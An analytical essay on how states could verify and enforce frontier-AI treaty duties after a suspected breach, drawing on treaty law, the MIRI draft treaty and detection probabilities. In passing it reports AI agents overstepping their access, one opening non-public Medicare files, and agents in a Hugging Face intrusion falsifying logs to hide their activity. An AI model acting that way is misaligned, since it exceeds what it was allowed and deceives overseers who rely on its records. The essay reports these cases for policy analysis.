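# Enforcing verification and reporting duties in international AI agreements after a breach

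## Verification and reporting duties, and why a breach puts them at risk

In an international agreement on frontier AI, governments accept common rules for the most capable AI systems. The rules might cap the size of the systems that developers may train, or require that humans make certain military decisions. A government that accepts such a rule gives something up, and it will want to know that its rivals have given up the same. The agreement therefore also needs rules that let the parties check on one another and rules that make them warn one another when an AI system does something dangerous.

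A suspected breach puts verification and reporting duties at risk because the other parties may want to respond by closing their own facilities to inspection or withholding their own warnings. Everyone would then know less when they most need information. No agreement with such duties for frontier AI appears to be in force, so anyone drafting one must reason largely from treaty law, arms control and other disputes between states.

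### Limits, verification and reporting

An agreement's central restriction is its substantive limit. A common candidate is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a developer trains a model. Anyone who knows the site can easily estimate this total by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Large runs also need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders have some chance of noticing them.

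A verification duty is an obligation to let others check compliance. It can take several forms:

- Declarations: each party lists its large data centres, the chips in them and the training runs it plans. Inspectors can then compare the list with what they find.
- Inspections: each party admits inspectors to its declared sites on a regular schedule. An agreement may add challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request.
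- Chip monitoring: each party shares records of where its chips are, or data from devices that log how heavily the chips work.
- Non-interference: each party promises not to obstruct the others' national technical means, that is, their own remote monitoring by satellites and signals collection. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a promise in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

A party can break a verification duty without exceeding the agreement's limit. A state that hides a data centre has violated its duty to declare it, even if every model it trains there stays below the limit.

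An incident-reporting duty requires a state to tell other states or an international body promptly about a dangerous AI event. Inspections and declarations are used to check whether a party is cheating, while an incident notice lets the recipients protect themselves, for example by disconnecting a system or by recognising that the event was an accident. A state that complies with every limit may still owe a notice, and the states that need it may not be involved in any dispute over compliance.

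### Three parties and an undeclared site

Suppose three states, A, B and C, have an agreement that caps any training run at 10²⁷ operations and requires inspections of large data centres and prompt notice of serious incidents. The cap is an interdependent obligation, meaning that each party complies only because all the others do, so one breach changes every party's position. (Disarmament is the standard example.) A's satellites then detect 200 megawatts of unexplained power use at a site that B never declared.

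A's analysts can estimate the site's computing capacity. If each chip, with its cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site could hold about 143,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the site would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ a day and pass the cap after some 200 days. But power readings do not show what the electricity is used for. B may be running an aluminium smelter or serving existing models to customers, and only someone inside the building could tell.

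A may be tempted to respond to B's hidden site by barring inspectors from its own data centres until B opens up, and perhaps by withholding incident notices as well. Nobody outside A could then confirm that A respects the cap. B, even if it has an innocent explanation, would have new grounds to suspect A and a ready excuse to turn inspectors away too. A would therefore be less likely to get what it most needs, which is access to B. C, which has broken no rule, would no longer be able to check on either partner.

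There is still a case for A to refuse B's inspectors. Inspections can expose commercial and military secrets, and a government that keeps admitting inspectors from a suspected cheat will be accused at home of being naive. Refusal is quick and involves no force. The threat of refusal may also deter some parties from cheating, because a state that values its access to A's data centres would risk losing it. The strength of this argument depends on whether B cares more about inspecting A than about hiding its own site.

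### The responses open to A

A has four kinds of response to consider, and each has a distinct legal meaning:

- Suspension: a temporary release from performing a treaty, in whole or in part, while the treaty stays in existence. A would tell B that, for the time being, it no longer owes B access to its data centres.
- Countermeasure: an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act by an injured state, meant to bring a wrongdoing state back to compliance. Here A would still owe the access but would refuse it, and would rely on B's earlier wrong to justify the refusal.
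- Retorsion: an unfriendly but lawful response, which needs no prior breach to justify it. A might end a voluntary research exchange with B, or halt technical aid that no treaty obliges it to give.
- Withdrawal: a party's exit from a treaty under the treaty's own terms, usually after a notice period. A's duties would end towards C as well as towards B.

Suspending a treaty and taking a countermeasure can look identical from outside, since inspectors are denied access in both cases. But they fall under separate bodies of law with different conditions. Suspension depends largely on a material breach, which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines as a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Countermeasures have other limits, including on which duties a state may set aside.

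Diplomats often use "countermeasures" more loosely than international lawyers do. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that in November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry threatened "countermeasures" against new American chip restrictions. The word could have covered any retaliation, whether or not it was lawful in itself. A drafter has to distinguish this broad meaning from the legal one.

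Reciprocity means making one's own performance depend on the other side's. A protected duty is one that the treaty exempts from reciprocity, so no party may suspend or withhold it in response to another party's breach.

### The US-China channel

The nearest thing to an incident-reporting arrangement between the two leading AI powers dates from September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two items but called the technology AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly on timing. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Berkowitz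 (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and lead American official in the talks, said that each government would be able to warn the other of a serious incident over a direct line, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public materials still did not give a threshold for a reportable incident, name the line's staff, or set out what either government should do after an alert.

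The arrangement has no enforcement or verification mechanism either. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, one of the voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to try to reduce opacity and the risk of accidental escalation. The model is the Cold War hotline of 1963, which shows that such measures can be useful in a crisis, though they are also relatively easy to abandon. If that classification is right, neither government is legally obliged to notify the other, and one that stopped giving notice because of a grievance would be engaging in retorsion, which needs no legal excuse.

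The grievance that interrupts cooperation need not concern AI. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same mechanism deals with tariffs, and the two countries' trade truce was due to expire in January 2027. The same officials conduct both sets of talks, so a quarrel over chips or minerals could interrupt the AI dialogue. Something similar happened in 2022, when China closed several military channels after a dispute over Taiwan. Military contacts have since recovered. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a crisis-communications meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month.

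It is unclear whether the promised November exchange on AI took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said both sides had confirmed the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of it. The only evidence is a single report of a plan, so it would be wrong to credit the exchange with any result.

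Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

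Bessent described a more definite outcome the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two countries thus have the beginnings of a substantive limit and of a reporting arrangement, but no verification duty for either.

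### The Council of Europe convention

Europe is further along in making AI treaties, though on a different subject. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it, but China took no part in the negotiations. The convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only the states that ratify. A signature alone creates no duty to report, so a drafter who wants to rely on the convention against a particular government should first check whether that government has ratified it.

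Reporting under the convention is slow. Article 24 requires each party to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public bodies and private companies. The convention does not cap compute, provide for inspections or require urgent notice of a dangerous event. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests. These choices are reasonable for a human rights treaty, where the usual question is whether a state's laws and institutions are adequate, but they give little help to a government that needs to know within a week what happened in a foreign laboratory.

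### How long a warning can take

A warning can arrive late even when no government is trying to withhold it, as a case from Australia shows. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal that holds statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SBS News and The Straits Times reported that the company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the files were opened. The agent had been taking part in an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The harm may have been slight, but if the agent had been more destructive, the same delay would have left the affected state for twelve weeks without the warning it needed to defend itself.

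The delay has two parts, which call for different remedies. From June until August, OpenAI itself did not know about the incident, so only better monitoring by the developer could have helped. A duty on governments to pass on what they hear would have made no difference. OpenAI then knew about the incident for 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out, before the government learned of it on 10 September. If a treaty's deadline runs from the moment a government learns of an incident, the countdown in a case like this starts only after both periods have passed.

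Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American public broadcaster VOA that the United States and China would both first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two countries could then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it.

The threshold for notification is hard to settle. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An intrusion like the Medicare one would meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and the same intrusion probably would not qualify. A low threshold produces many notices about small events, each of which may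 reveal something about a developer's systems. But setting it high risks no notice being sent in the early hours of an incident, when nobody yet knows how bad it is.

Companies' own records may not settle the matter quickly either. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. The victim of such an intrusion may notice it before the developer does, so the victim may need to report it too. A duty that only requires the developer's state to notify the victim's state would not cover that case.

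The same delays would matter more in the dispute between A, B and C. Suppose A has stopped sending incident notices to put pressure on B over the undeclared site, and an agent then escapes from a laboratory in A and disables hospital systems in B and C. C has done nothing wrong, but its hospitals lose the time in which they could have disconnected their networks. B, which A has just accused of cheating, has only its own logs to help it decide whether the intrusion is an accident or a reprisal.

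## Confirming a suspected breach

Before A responds to the unexplained power use at B's undeclared site, it needs to turn its satellite reading into a finding that other governments will accept. It has to ask B for an explanation, look for evidence that does not depend on the satellites, get inspectors into the building and work out who was responsible. Somebody then has to decide whether B broke the agreement.

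### How much one alarm proves

Suppose A's analysts think that 5% of sites like this one hide a prohibited training run. Their monitoring raises an alarm at 80% of sites that hide one and 5% of sites that don't. Out of 10,000 sites like this one, 500 hide a run, and the monitoring flags 400 of them. It also flags 475 of the other 9,500. Only 400 of the 875 alarms are correct, so one alarm raises the probability of a prohibited run from 5% to about 46%.

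A flagged site is less likely to be in breach than most people expect from equipment with an 80% detection rate. Compliant sites outnumber violating ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

A second monitor with the same rates would confirm 320 of the 400 genuine alarms and about 24 of the 475 false ones. The probability of cheating rises to about 93% if the second monitor also raises an alarm and falls to about 15% if it does not.

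These figures hold only if the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's. An aluminium smelter would set off two monitors that both measure power, so the second alarm would leave the probability at 46%. Even if the second monitor repeats the first one's result only half the time and works independently otherwise, two alarms raise the probability to only 59%.

The probability of B after an alarm also depends on the starting estimate. One alarm raises an estimate of 1% to about 14%, and an estimate of 20% to 80%. Two governments can therefore accept the same reading, agree on how reliable the equipment is, and still disagree about how likely B is.

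### Evidence with different weaknesses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

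Few of the technical layers would help A, because a site that B never declared would have no monitoring devices. Most of these layers are also unfinished. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first, though physical inspections could begin immediately. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres.

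Chip records would complement A's satellite reading well, because an innocent explanation for one signal probably would not explain the other. If the site is full of AI chips, B must have bought, made or smuggled them. A smelter would explain high power use but not a gap in the chip records. The gap might only mean that chips are sitting in a warehouse, but stored chips would not explain the power use.

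A might also find a witness. According to Baker and colleagues, the people who could know about a hidden cluster include construction and maintenance workers, suppliers of chips and energy, procurement staff, and the researchers who use it. A technician's eyewitness account of the racks is a different kind of evidence from a satellite image. But if two intelligence agencies rely on the same technician, A should count their reports as one source.

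### Asking for an explanation

The most detailed procedure for confirming a suspected breach of an AI agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An Executive Council of governments and a technical body under a Director-General would be in charge.

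Under Article XI of the draft, A would notify B of its concern and inform the Director-General and the Council. B would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. If the answer did not satisfy A, it could ask the Council for help. The Council could then share what it knows, have the technical body compile documents or hold closed technical sessions. A could also request a challenge inspection.

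Scher and colleagues adapted the clarification procedure in their MIRI draft from *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to 10 days for clarification. They chose 5 days because digital developments spread quickly, and they concede that even 5 may be too long. But *Article IX* also requires the state to supply enough information to resolve the doubt and to explain how the information resolves it. The MIRI draft requires only "clarification", so a one-line reply that the site is a smelter would arguably be enough.

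If the first answer does not resolve the doubt, the accusing state can seek clarification through the convention's Executive Council, which must forward the request within 24 hours and can call for a group of experts to examine the evidence. The state can request a special session of all the parties if the doubt remains after 60 days, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent.

How much these deadlines matter depends on the cap. At about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, the site in B would use 2.5% of the three states' cap in 5 days, 5% in 10 days and 30% in 60 days. A would therefore gain little from halving the time for clarification, but would lose a great deal if the dispute went unresolved for two months. Under MIRI's much lower cap, the same site could complete a prohibited run in about five hours, long before B had to acknowledge A's notice.

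No clarification procedure could work fast enough to prevent such a breach. The MIRI draft addresses the problem earlier by requiring parties to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. A would then have to prove only that B had such a cluster outside a declared facility, not what B had trained on it. Finding a hidden cluster early also matters because, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out, a system that detects a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

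### Getting inspectors into the building

Article X of the MIRI draft allows a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". Once the Council calls for one, the host state must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, others may watch the site and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. A country can face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

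The 24 hours begin only when the Council has decided, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. The Council must decide by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. If B is one of them, it can veto the inspection of its own site. B can also obstruct the inspection by rejecting the inspectors, because both the inspected party and the requesting party must approve them.

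The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the opposite rule. Any party may demand an inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and three-quarters of all its members must vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in that vote.

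The convention's Council has 41 members, according to the *Executive Council* page of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention. A suspected state would therefore need 31 other governments to block an inspection. It also cannot count on having a seat on the Council. In 2023 the members voted Russia off for the first time, according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank.

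One argument for MIRI's consensus rule is that neither the United States nor China is likely to join a body that could send inspectors into its military data centres over its objection, and an agreement without either would achieve little. Scher and colleagues also expect the two countries to rely on their own intelligence, and would have the technical body pass all its information to both. But A's ambiguous reading came from intelligence, so A needs someone inside the building to resolve it.

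The veto is more dangerous when combined with Article XII, which lets a state take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that another is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions can include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The state must treat them as a last resort and, except in urgent cases, try measures such as sanctions first, but it does not need the Council's prior approval. B could therefore block the inspection that might clear it, while A remained free to attack the site. Excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote on inspections would prevent this outcome, but the Council would need more members than its two founders.

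Even with better voting rules, states may not use their right to request a challenge inspection. Greengarden called such a request "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), more than two decades after the convention took effect. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who studied 33 arms control treaties, observe that states have tended not to invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a great-power patron. They propose that anomalies in computing data should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

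Automatic triggers would need careful setting. Suppose a country has 100 honest data centres and the monitors check each one every quarter. A 5% false-alarm rate would then trigger 20 needless inspections a year, which is the MIRI draft's entire annual limit. Requiring two independent alarms would cut that to about one a year, but each check would catch 64% of cheating instead of 80%. That is probably a good trade, because a training run lasting several months would give the monitors more than one chance to detect it.

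If B refuses inspectors, that is some evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define non-cooperation as a procedural breach. How strongly a refusal suggests cheating depends on how often honest states refuse. If 90% of cheating states and 45% of honest states would refuse, a refusal raises A's estimate of the probability that B is cheating only from 46% to 63%. If only 5% of honest states would refuse, the estimate rises to 94%.

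Drafters can influence that last figure. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect sensitive installations and unrelated secrets, and propose alternatives to full access, provided it makes every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance. An honest government with a military laboratory in the inspected building then has less reason to turn inspectors away. Under the MIRI draft, a Council member that vetoed an inspection would be exercising its right to vote, so A would struggle to call the veto a breach.

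### Five explanations for the same site

Finding the chips and signs of a large training run does not by itself show that B's government cheated. The discovery has several possible explanations, and the evidence that distinguishes them is mostly about who knew what, and when.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| B's government cheated | Officials ordered, paid for or guarded the project; staff had a cover story | B's regulator was already investigating the site |
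| A company cheated and B failed to stop it | The company filed false declarations with B's own regulator | State agencies funded the run or used the model |
| Accident | Plans and approvals show a smaller run; staff stopped it when they noticed | The overrun happened repeatedly; someone altered the logs |
| Late report | Dated messages show officials slowly passing the matter upwards | B sent its notice only after A had asked about the site |
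| Honest dispute over a definition | B announced its interpretation earlier and applies it to everyone | B adopted the interpretation after the alarm |

Disputes over definitions can look like cheating. Suppose a company in B trains a model with 8 × 10²⁶ operations and later refines it with another 3 × 10²⁶. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁷ exceeds the cap if the two stages count together, but both stages are legal if they count separately. An inspector could establish every number and still be unable to say whether B broke the rule. The MIRI draft settles some of these questions in advance, such as how to count operations performed at different numerical precisions.

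More than one explanation can also be true. A company may exceed the cap by accident, and B's government may then delay its report out of embarrassment. A single finding that "B cheated" would obscure the difference between the innocent overrun and the breach of the reporting duty.

The MIRI draft risks doing something similar. Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits aims to create superintelligence. This spares the accuser from having to prove intent, which is difficult. But the same presumption would cover an accidental overrun, and the alleged aim is part of what justifies Protective Actions under Article XII. It would be safer to let the presumption support an inspection or a temporary shutdown, and to require evidence of intent for anything harsher.

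### Company or state

A company's conduct does not automatically count as its government's under international law. A state alleging a breach would generally have to show that the company acted on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. Treaties can reduce this difficulty by giving states a duty of their own. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, each party agrees not to exceed the training limits and not to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. A government could still argue that it had not "permitted" a training run it failed to notice, so drafters should specify what level of supervision the duty requires.

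Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to help identify who committed a violation. A cloud provider or host government should normally detect a violation on its own computers or territory sooner than a foreign inspector would. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the party it names. If it says nothing, that may indicate it was complicit.

If state B doesn't report a prohibited run in its data centres, its silence is strong evidence of complicity only if an innocent government would probably have detected the run. Suppose a complicit government would stay silent 95% of the time, while an innocent government with good oversight would miss the run 10% of the time. Silence then multiplies the odds of complicity by 9.5. If B's oversight is so poor that it would miss 60% of such runs, silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. State A therefore needs to know how well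 B supervises its data centres before it interprets a missing report.

A report can also mislead, because a complicit government that expects discovery may denounce the company to protect itself. Investigators should therefore check whether B reported before or after A's first question. They should also establish when the company and the government each knew, since those dates differed in the Medicare case. They should check logs against records the developer doesn't control, such as the grid operator's, because the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified their logs.

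Baker and colleagues note that large AI data centres often have their own electrical substations or adjacent power plants. Somebody in B presumably approved a 200-megawatt connection, so the government can hardly claim it did not know about the building, though it may have been deceived about what was happening inside.

The International Court of Justice faced a comparable problem in the Corfu Channel case, decided in 1949 after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines. But since Britain could not easily gather evidence there, the court let it rely more freely on inference, and concluded that Albania must have known. A could make a similar argument about B, using the grid connection as part of its evidence.

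### Who decides, and how much proof they need

A could decide for itself whether a breach occurred. It has the intelligence and can act quickly, but it would be judging its own complaint, and C might reasonably want a second opinion. A council can represent more governments, though its members may vote according to their alliances. In the MIRI draft, a finding of violation appears to need the same consensus as an inspection, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

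A technical body should be better at establishing facts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Governments can still challenge the secretariat's authority. When OPCW members tasked their Technical Secretariat with identifying who had used chemical weapons, Russia objected that the decision exceeded the organisation's powers and intruded on those of the UN Security Council. It also pointed out that only 82 of 193 member states had voted in favour (Orakhelashvili, 2020).

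A court would be more detached, but it needs the parties' consent to hear the case and usually takes years. The most workable arrangement is probably for a technical body to report the facts by a fixed date and for a council without the accuser and the accused to decide on the consequences. A court could review the decision later. The Chemical Weapons Convention follows the first part of this pattern. Inspectors report what they found and how well the state cooperated, and the Council considers whether a breach occurred. The Council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may examine whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

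The standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If F is the harm from responding to an innocent state and M is the harm from failing to respond to a guilty one, a response is worthwhile when the probability of guilt exceeds F / (F + M). If a needless question does a tenth as much harm as ignoring real cheating, the threshold is about 9%, and A's single alarm at 46% easily justifies asking. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, as they might be for limited sanctions, the threshold is 50% and A needs more evidence. For a response such as a military strike, where acting against an innocent B would be 19 times worse than failing to act against a guilty one, the threshold is 95%, and even two independent alarms, at 93%, would not reach it.

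Baker and colleagues' options for ambiguous findings escalate in steps, which fits this reasoning. The verifying side first requests clarification, then investigates the suspicious site more closely, then asks for more intrusive access. In extreme cases it may demand a temporary shutdown of computing clusters, and the parties may also impose partial penalties. The early steps do little harm if B is innocent, and they produce evidence for the later ones. A shutdown is expensive, but B can restart its machines if the suspicion proves false.

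International courts also require more proof when the charge is more serious. In Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007, the International Court of Justice required fully conclusive evidence for charges as serious as genocide. The MIRI draft, by contrast, uses the same word, "credible", for the information that justifies an inspection and the evidence that justifies a strike, without defining it in either case. A drafter could keep the low standard for inspections but require direct evidence from the site or at least two independent sources for force or any response that is hard to reverse.

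A high standard of proof can leave a dispute unresolved while the suspected party continues the suspected activity. The United States and Russia argued for years over whether a missile violated the INF Treaty, without settling the facts. A low standard risks punishing an innocent state, which may then retaliate.

Neither technical experts nor a formula can choose this standard for governments, because governments will disagree about the consequences. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but as Daley explains, neither number came from them. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept. Daley also describes how opponents of a test ban treated any possibility of evasion as a reason to reject it.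 A, B and C should agree on the standard before they know whom it will favour. If they wait until a breach is suspected, A will have a reason to argue for a low standard and B for a high one.

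## When treaty law allows a party to suspend its duties

Suppose an investigation has confirmed that B hid a data centre, and A wants to suspend some of its own duties. The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 42, a state may suspend a treaty only as that treaty or the convention allows. B's breach does not automatically suspend the treaty, so A remains bound until it has taken the proper steps.

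The convention covers only written agreements governed by international law, so it would not apply to the US-China incident channel if that is a voluntary arrangement.

### Which breaches are material

A can invoke Article 60 only if B has committed a material breach. One kind is repudiating the treaty, for example if B announces that it no longer considers itself bound and expels every inspector. The other is breaking a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, and most disputes will be about this kind.

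The drafting history supports treating a refused inspection as a material breach, although B might argue that inspections are only a means to the treaty's purpose of limiting dangerous training. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the convention, avoided the phrase "fundamental breach" because it might suggest that only a treaty's central provisions count. The commentary in the Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains that an ancillary provision may have been very important in persuading a state to join.

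Humphrey Waldock, the commission member who prepared the draft, had used compulsory arbitration as his example in *Second report on the law of treaties* (Waldock, 1963). He described an arbitration clause as purely ancillary, but thought some parties might never have joined the treaty without it, so a refusal to arbitrate would undermine the basis of their consent. His draft listed such a refusal as a material breach in its own right. The final text has no such list, but the commission kept his reasoning about ancillary provisions.

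The case for suspending treaty duties is stronger when a party refuses inspections than when it refuses arbitration. Governments may join a treaty without expecting to litigate over it, but few would cap their own training runs if they couldn't check on their rivals. In 1991 the UN Security Council called Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors a "material breach" of the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War. This is only an analogy, because the Council had imposed those terms by resolution, not by treaty.

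Article 60 refers to the importance of the provision violated but not to the severity of the violation. *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018) cites commentators who would also require the violation to be substantial, and the commission agreed unanimously that only serious breaches should count. A would probably have the right to suspend if B refused inspectors for months, but probably not if B turned them away for one afternoon because of a fire alarm.

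The test leaves a lot of room for argument. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 692nd meeting* (1963), Commission member Herbert Briggs complained that almost any breach would satisfy an earlier version of the test. Another member, Alfred Verdross, saw no objective way to separate material breaches from others.

Whether hiding an incident is a material breach depends heavily on how the parties write the treaty. If prompt warning is one of its stated purposes, deliberately hiding a serious incident should qualify. If the treaty is mainly about compute and has only one article on notices, B could admit that it broke the article but deny that the article was essential. A notice that arrives a few days late is an even weaker ground for suspension, since B might owe compensation for the delay without giving A any right to suspend.

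### When only two states are parties

Suppose first that A and B are the only parties. Article 60(1) entitles A to "invoke the breach as a ground" for terminating the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. The International Law Commission chose the words "invoke as a ground" to make clear that an injured state cannot simply declare a treaty terminated. If B denies that it hid the site or that the breach was material, the two states must try to settle the dispute peacefully.

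A has to show that the duty to declare data centres was essential. Shabtai Rosenne, an Israeli member of the commission, argued in 1963 that any breach of a two-party treaty would be material, because every provision must matter to both sides. That rule would have made A's task easier, but the final text did not adopt it.

A does not have to suspend the same duty B broke. Waldock's draft would have let the injured state suspend either the whole treaty or only the provision the other side had violated. The final wording, "in whole or in part", has no such restriction. A could respond to the undeclared site by suspending the cap on training runs, the inspections, the incident notices or all of them. Lawyers disagree about whether the response must also be proportionate to the breach.

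Suspension releases both sides, though, because Article 72 frees the parties from performing the suspended provisions "in their mutual relations". If A suspends the articles on inspection, B no longer owes A access to its data centres, including the one it hid. A cannot use suspension to refuse inspections while still requiring B to accept them. It would need a countermeasure to do that, since a countermeasure leaves the underlying duties in place.

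Suspending inspections is therefore a poor choice for a government that wants to get inspectors into B. If A fears falling behind, suspending only the cap makes more sense. A could then train larger models to keep pace, and each side could still see what the other was doing.

A also has to wait until the other party has breached the treaty. Hungary acted too early in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped its share of the work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia began building an alternative that would divert the river on its own territory. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, partly because of this alternative, but Czechoslovakia did not divert the river until that October.

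The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had terminated the treaty too early. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water, not when it built the works that made the diversion possible. The court also found that Hungary's own earlier conduct had prejudiced its right to terminate. The treaty stayed in force although both sides had broken it.

A could easily make Hungary's mistake. B's site would need about 200 days to reach the cap. If A suspended the treaty over the cap on day 50, it would be acting too early, even if B fully intended to exceed it. But B would already have breached its duty to declare the site, so A should base its case on that breach. Drafters should also specify when the duty to declare begins. If it begins only when the chips are switched on, A could not suspend the treaty over an undeclared data centre that is still being built.

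### When there are three or more parties

With C in the treaty as well, Article 60(2) offers three routes:

- Joint suspension: all the parties except B agree unanimously to suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or to terminate it. They can do so only in their relations with B, or among all the parties.
- Suspension by a specially affected party: a state that the breach has harmed in particular suspends the treaty between itself and B.
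- General suspension: any party except B suspends the treaty "with respect to itself", towards everyone. It may do this only if the treaty's character is such that one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party" as to further performance.

Joint suspension requires the agreement of every party except the one in breach, so C can veto it. A has to persuade only one other government in a treaty with three parties, but 48 in a treaty with 50.

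A would probably struggle to qualify as specially affected by a hidden training run, since the run threatens C just as much. A would have a much stronger claim if B had concealed an escaped agent that then disabled hospitals in A.

Even then, suspending inspections towards B alone may be impractical. If a joint inspectorate visits A's data centres and reports to every party, B will see the results whenever A admits the inspectors. If A keeps them out, it violates its duty to C. A would need a way for the inspectorate to share its findings with C but not with B.

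General suspension, in which a party suspends a treaty toward all the other parties, exists largely because of disarmament treaties. The International Law Commission explained that governments had raised the problem of a state that faces a rearming neighbour. The state may be unable to protect itself unless it also builds weapons, but doing so would break its promise to all the other parties. The commission therefore decided that any party must be able to suspend a treaty of this kind without first obtaining the others' agreement.

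A cap on training compute has the same structure. If A trains a model above the cap to keep up with B, it also exceeds the cap it owes to C. General suspension would therefore probably be available under an AI treaty with such a cap, unless the treaty rules it out.

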